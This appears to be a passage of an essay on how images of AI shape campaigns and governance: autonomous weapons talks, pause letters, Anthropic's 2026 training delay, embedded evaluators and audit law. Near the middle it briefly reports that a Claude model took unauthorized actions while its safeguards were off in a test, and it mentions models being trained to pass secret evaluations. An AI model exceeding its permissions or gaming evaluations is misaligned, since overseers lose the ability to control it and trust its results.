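Charli Carpenter, whose survey found that the "killer robots" label hardly changed opinions, also studied the people who use it. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (Carpenter, 2016), she interviewed leading advocates at length and observed key campaign events as a participant. She was exploring what political scientists call *constitutive* theories, which concern how science fiction supplies the ideas people use to think about a weapon, rather than whether a film pushed a government into a decision.

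Carpenter writes on Good Authority that journalists were comparing autonomous weapons to *The Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica* as early as 2007, the year scientists first raised the alarm. The campaign did not begin until 2013. In between, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of concerned academics, asked humanitarian disarmament organisations for help. The organisations refused because of the hype, fearing that people would see the issue as science fiction.

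The films seem to have held the campaign back at first. The campaigners themselves gave the hype as a reason, which is better evidence of influence than a resemblance between a policy and a film's plot. They may have had other reasons too, such as a lack of staff or money.

Once campaigners had taken up the issue of autonomous weapons, they became more willing to refer to fiction. Human Rights Watch subtitled its 2012 report *The Case against Killer Robots*. In February 2014, the month a new *RoboCop* film came out, Mary Wareham, the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, published a post on the campaign's website titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages".

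The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on both weapons and AI in general, also struggled with the old images. One of its staff told Hilden, in *How new science fiction could help us improve AI*, that in the early days every article about its work on AI risk came with a picture of the Terminator. In 2017 the institute and the computer scientist Stuart Russell made a short film, *Slaughterbots*, and showed it to diplomats in Geneva. In the film, swarms of cheap, palm-sized drones recognise their victims' faces and kill them. At the end Russell tells viewers that there is still time to prevent this future, so the film, unlike *The Terminator*, presents a remedy along with the danger.

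Carpenter concludes from her survey that the campaigners were expressing a concern the public already had. But the campaigners also had to persuade governments.

### What the Geneva conference decided

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts landmines and blinding lasers. The 128 countries that have ratified it are in effect overseeing themselves, and they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

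Before the conference of November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, but they failed. On 21 November, the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's head of disarmament called this a "significant achievement", while admitting that it might be seen as falling short. The campaign complained of a "watered-down mandate".

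CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weak wording to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also cites opposition from the United States and Russia.

The conference did not settle whether the rules will be legally binding. If they are a voluntary code rather than a treaty, a country that uses a forbidden weapon will be breaking a promise but not the law. No text exists yet, so it is also unclear how much human control will be enough and who will check. Checking will be hard in any case, because a drone that needs a soldier's approval to fire may differ only in its software from one that doesn't.

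Public images of AI favoured the campaign against autonomous weapons more than most campaigns for AI oversight, but they did not decide its outcome. The story about murderous machines is famous, and majorities in favour of the weapons are rare. Most governments also wanted rules. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, backed further consultations by 166 votes to 3. Yet the campaign took 13 years to get a mandate to draft something, because a few governments that wanted to avoid restrictions could block it. Public unease may have helped to start the talks and keep them going, but it could not remove those governments' veto.

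The talks do fairly well on visible authorship, since seven governments put their names to a proposal and everyone knows roughly who resisted it. They do worse on reasons, because a government can withhold its consent without having to convince anyone. States have almost all the opportunities to challenge a decision. Civilians in war zones have the most to lose, but only a campaign group represents them, and it cannot vote.

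Governments and their armed forces would have to accept and obey any rules on autonomous weapons. However strongly the public dislikes these weapons, an army that thinks it needs them to survive a war may still refuse to give them up.

### Two appeals for a pause

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

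The letter's story was close to the expert argument about loss of control. The signatories asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might one day outsmart and replace them, and mentioned no robots or wars. They also argued on grounds of legitimacy that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions. But they appealed first to those same leaders, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium only if the laboratories did not pause quickly and in a way that outsiders could verify.

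No major laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company within four months. Timnit Gebru, the founder of DAIR, and three colleagues replied that the letter focused on an imagined future and overlooked the harm companies were already doing. They rejected the story behind the pause but still wanted companies to be bound by rules on transparency and accountability.

In October 2025 the institute organised a much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. People who agree on little else can sign a single sentence more easily than a detailed plan, and the signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist.

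The statement's signatories want developers to wait until the public accepts superintelligence, whereas most writers ask whether the public will accept limits on AI. The principle is attractive but would be hard to apply, because nobody has said who would declare that the condition had been met, or how. Polls could hardly settle it, since their results depend so much on the alternatives offered.

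We cannot tell from either appeal whether people would accept a pause. Signers gave up nothing by signing, and because no laboratory stopped, nobody had to do without a product.

### Anthropic slows itself down

Anthropic's position on pausing changed several times in 2026. It had promised to stop training its models past a certain threshold of ability unless it could be certain they would be safe. Semafor reports that the company dropped this pledge in February, partly because an executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

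In June Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause AI development, loosely modelled on nuclear arms control. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the company gave few specifics but said that the leading laboratories would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the call to slow down was genuine.

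Anthropic then began to slow some of its own work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and let reassigned teams return only once they had met certain security criteria. The incidents involved models running without their normal cyber safeguards as part of a test. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress across the field, arguing that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up with AI's growing capabilities (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

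On 30 November Amodei announced a further step, a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining Anthropic's next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if necessary. It would also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable.

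Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a much smaller benefit. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The company's other research continues in the meantime, so starting one training run late slows its overall progress only slightly.

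Both can be right, because Amodei is measuring how much the delay harms the company and Lifland is measuring how much it benefits everyone else. The estimate also leaves out the delay's stated purpose. Six weeks of good security work could prevent the model's theft even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later.

The 14-day wait looks more useful in the same model. If Anthropic kept it up through the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposes as a legal requirement, would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These forecasts are very uncertain, and the group that made them wants a pause as soon as possible.

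The story told about AI development has also changed since the 2023 letter. Amodei describes a journey through treacherous country, on which people need to steer well and slow down a little, and rejects the image of a throw of "grim cosmic dice". Axios observes that the leading companies have settled on "pacing", a milder word than "pausing". Pacing is also more popular than pausing in American polls.

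### By what right does a company set the pace?

A company can delay its own product whenever it likes, just as a carmaker can launch a model in autumn instead of spring. Resuming development after the six-week pause is harder to justify. If Anthropic's warnings are correct, building more powerful AI puts everyone at risk, and ownership doesn't justify exposing people to a risk that most of them never agreed to.

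In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues against stopping AI development because it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would give up great benefits. He also believes that Anthropic makes the rest of the industry safer through a "Race to the Top". When recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then tend to take an interest in the practice.

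The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds this mechanism plausible but not reassuring. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he objects that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence and that its own safety standards are still far too low.

Even if Amodei is right about the consequences, he has shown only that the world is better off with Anthropic in it, which doesn't give the company authority over the pace of AI development. He also writes that "we would stop" if the company came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but the people who would have to reach that conclusion work for a firm that had just raised more than $81 billion from investors.

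Amodei accepts part of this objection. He wants governments to be able to stop a company from releasing a model, or from training it or using it internally, through a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland sees huge problems with giving governments this power but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. So Amodei, who heads the company, and Lifland, one of his critics, agree that a company should not make the final decision, though they disagree about whether to pause.

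Other critics are harsher. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, says the company warns of AI that could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges, and of trying to "amass power in the name of the greater good". More than 1,000 people signed it within a week.

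The signatories include Nate Soares of MIRI and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent accelerationist better known online as Beff Jezos. They picture AI in opposite ways and would presumably want opposite policies, but both object to this company's claim to power. People can evidently agree that somebody lacks the right to control AI without sharing an image of it, though they would need to agree on much more to choose who should control it instead.

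The critics were not entirely open about authorship themselves. On the day the statement appeared, the non-profit Center for AI Safety said in a press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it had "joined" a coalition in signing it. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote in the centre's newsletter, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026), that the centre had led it. Anthropic announced its delay 12 days after the statement appeared, but the timing doesn't show that the criticism had any effect, and Amodei gives other reasons for the delay.

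Anthropic's delay does well on authorship because Amodei announced it under his own name. He also gave his reasons in plain language, though outsiders can't easily check them. But outsiders had no way to challenge the decision. They couldn't have appealed for a longer delay or forced the company to keep the pledge it dropped in February. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, made a similar point to Fortune (2026) about the earlier pauses. He wants "predictable, verifiable pacing" across all the leading companies, rather than decisions each one makes as it goes along.

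### Examiners who are guests

Auditors could supply some of the verification that Adler wants. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with four organisations. The White House had meanwhile persuaded six companies to sign an accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Illinois went further by requiring audits by law, as the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

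| Arrangement | Who checks | Legal force | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Six METR staff | Voluntary | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce | Voluntary | Each works within an agreed scope; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays in publication |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The companies themselves and external auditors | Voluntary | Companies largely police themselves |
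| Illinois law, signed July 2026 | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 | Binding | Covers only large developers of frontier models |

Anthropic compares the METR staff to resident bank examiners, the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Unlike the image of a rebellious robot, this comparison presents AI as a risky but ordinary industry. It relies on people extending their acceptance of a familiar official to an unfamiliar one.

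The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's independence, because banks can't opt out of the laws that examiners act under, whereas METR works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. Anthropic withdrew a safety pledge in February and could also withdraw the invitation. METR is on OpenAI's list as well, so a small non-profit now depends on the goodwill of two competitors for its access.

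METR can be more open than bank examiners, whose reports on individual banks are confidential. It can publish its findings, so the public can read at least some of the reasons for its judgement. But banking also shows that access achieves little without enforcement. The Federal Reserve's supervisors had found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023, and the Fed's own review concluded that they had not done enough to make the bank fix them.

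Redactions are sometimes necessary, because a report that explained exactly how to get round a model's safeguards would help criminals, and companies have legitimate trade secrets. But a reader of a blacked-out paragraph can't tell whether the redaction protects the public or the company's reputation. OpenAI's right to request delays creates a similar problem, because a warning that arrives after a model's release is of little use to someone deciding whether to rely on the model. An independent referee for disputed redactions would help with both problems and give the evaluators a way to challenge the company.

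The American government has been less open about its own tests than the companies have been about theirs. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that only a select group of companies would know the details of how the White House plans to vet frontier models before release. Those companies are the developers themselves, so they could still train their models to pass the tests, which secrecy might otherwise prevent.

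The accord has a related weakness. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the signing, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. Audits can build confidence, but an honest auditor will sometimes have to destroy it. A company that wants audits mainly for reassurance has a reason to prefer auditors who find nothing. (The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.)

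### An audit that companies can't decline

Illinois is the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law's strongest claim to legitimacy is its authorship, because an elected legislature passed it in public and voters can remove the people responsible. Companies can't end the audits when they become inconvenient, but they can go to court to challenge how the law is applied. How well the public will understand the auditors' reasons will depend on their reports, which they have not yet written.

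The Illinois law raises a question similar to the one about Anthropic, because people all over the world use these companies' models but only Illinois voters elected the legislature. Still, a state that regulates what companies do within its borders has a much more familiar kind of authority than a company that sets the pace of a technology.

Congress could also override the state before the first audit. Lotz describes a continuing debate in Washington over *preemption*, in which a federal law would stop states from making their own. Amodei says federal rules should set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and Mowshowitz strongly agrees.

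The Gallup survey showed that Americans support independent testing, but there seems to be no evidence about whether they would accept the findings of METR or an Illinois auditor. Probably few have heard of either. The audits due in 2028 could provide some evidence, especially if one is unfavorable to a company whose products millions of people use every day.
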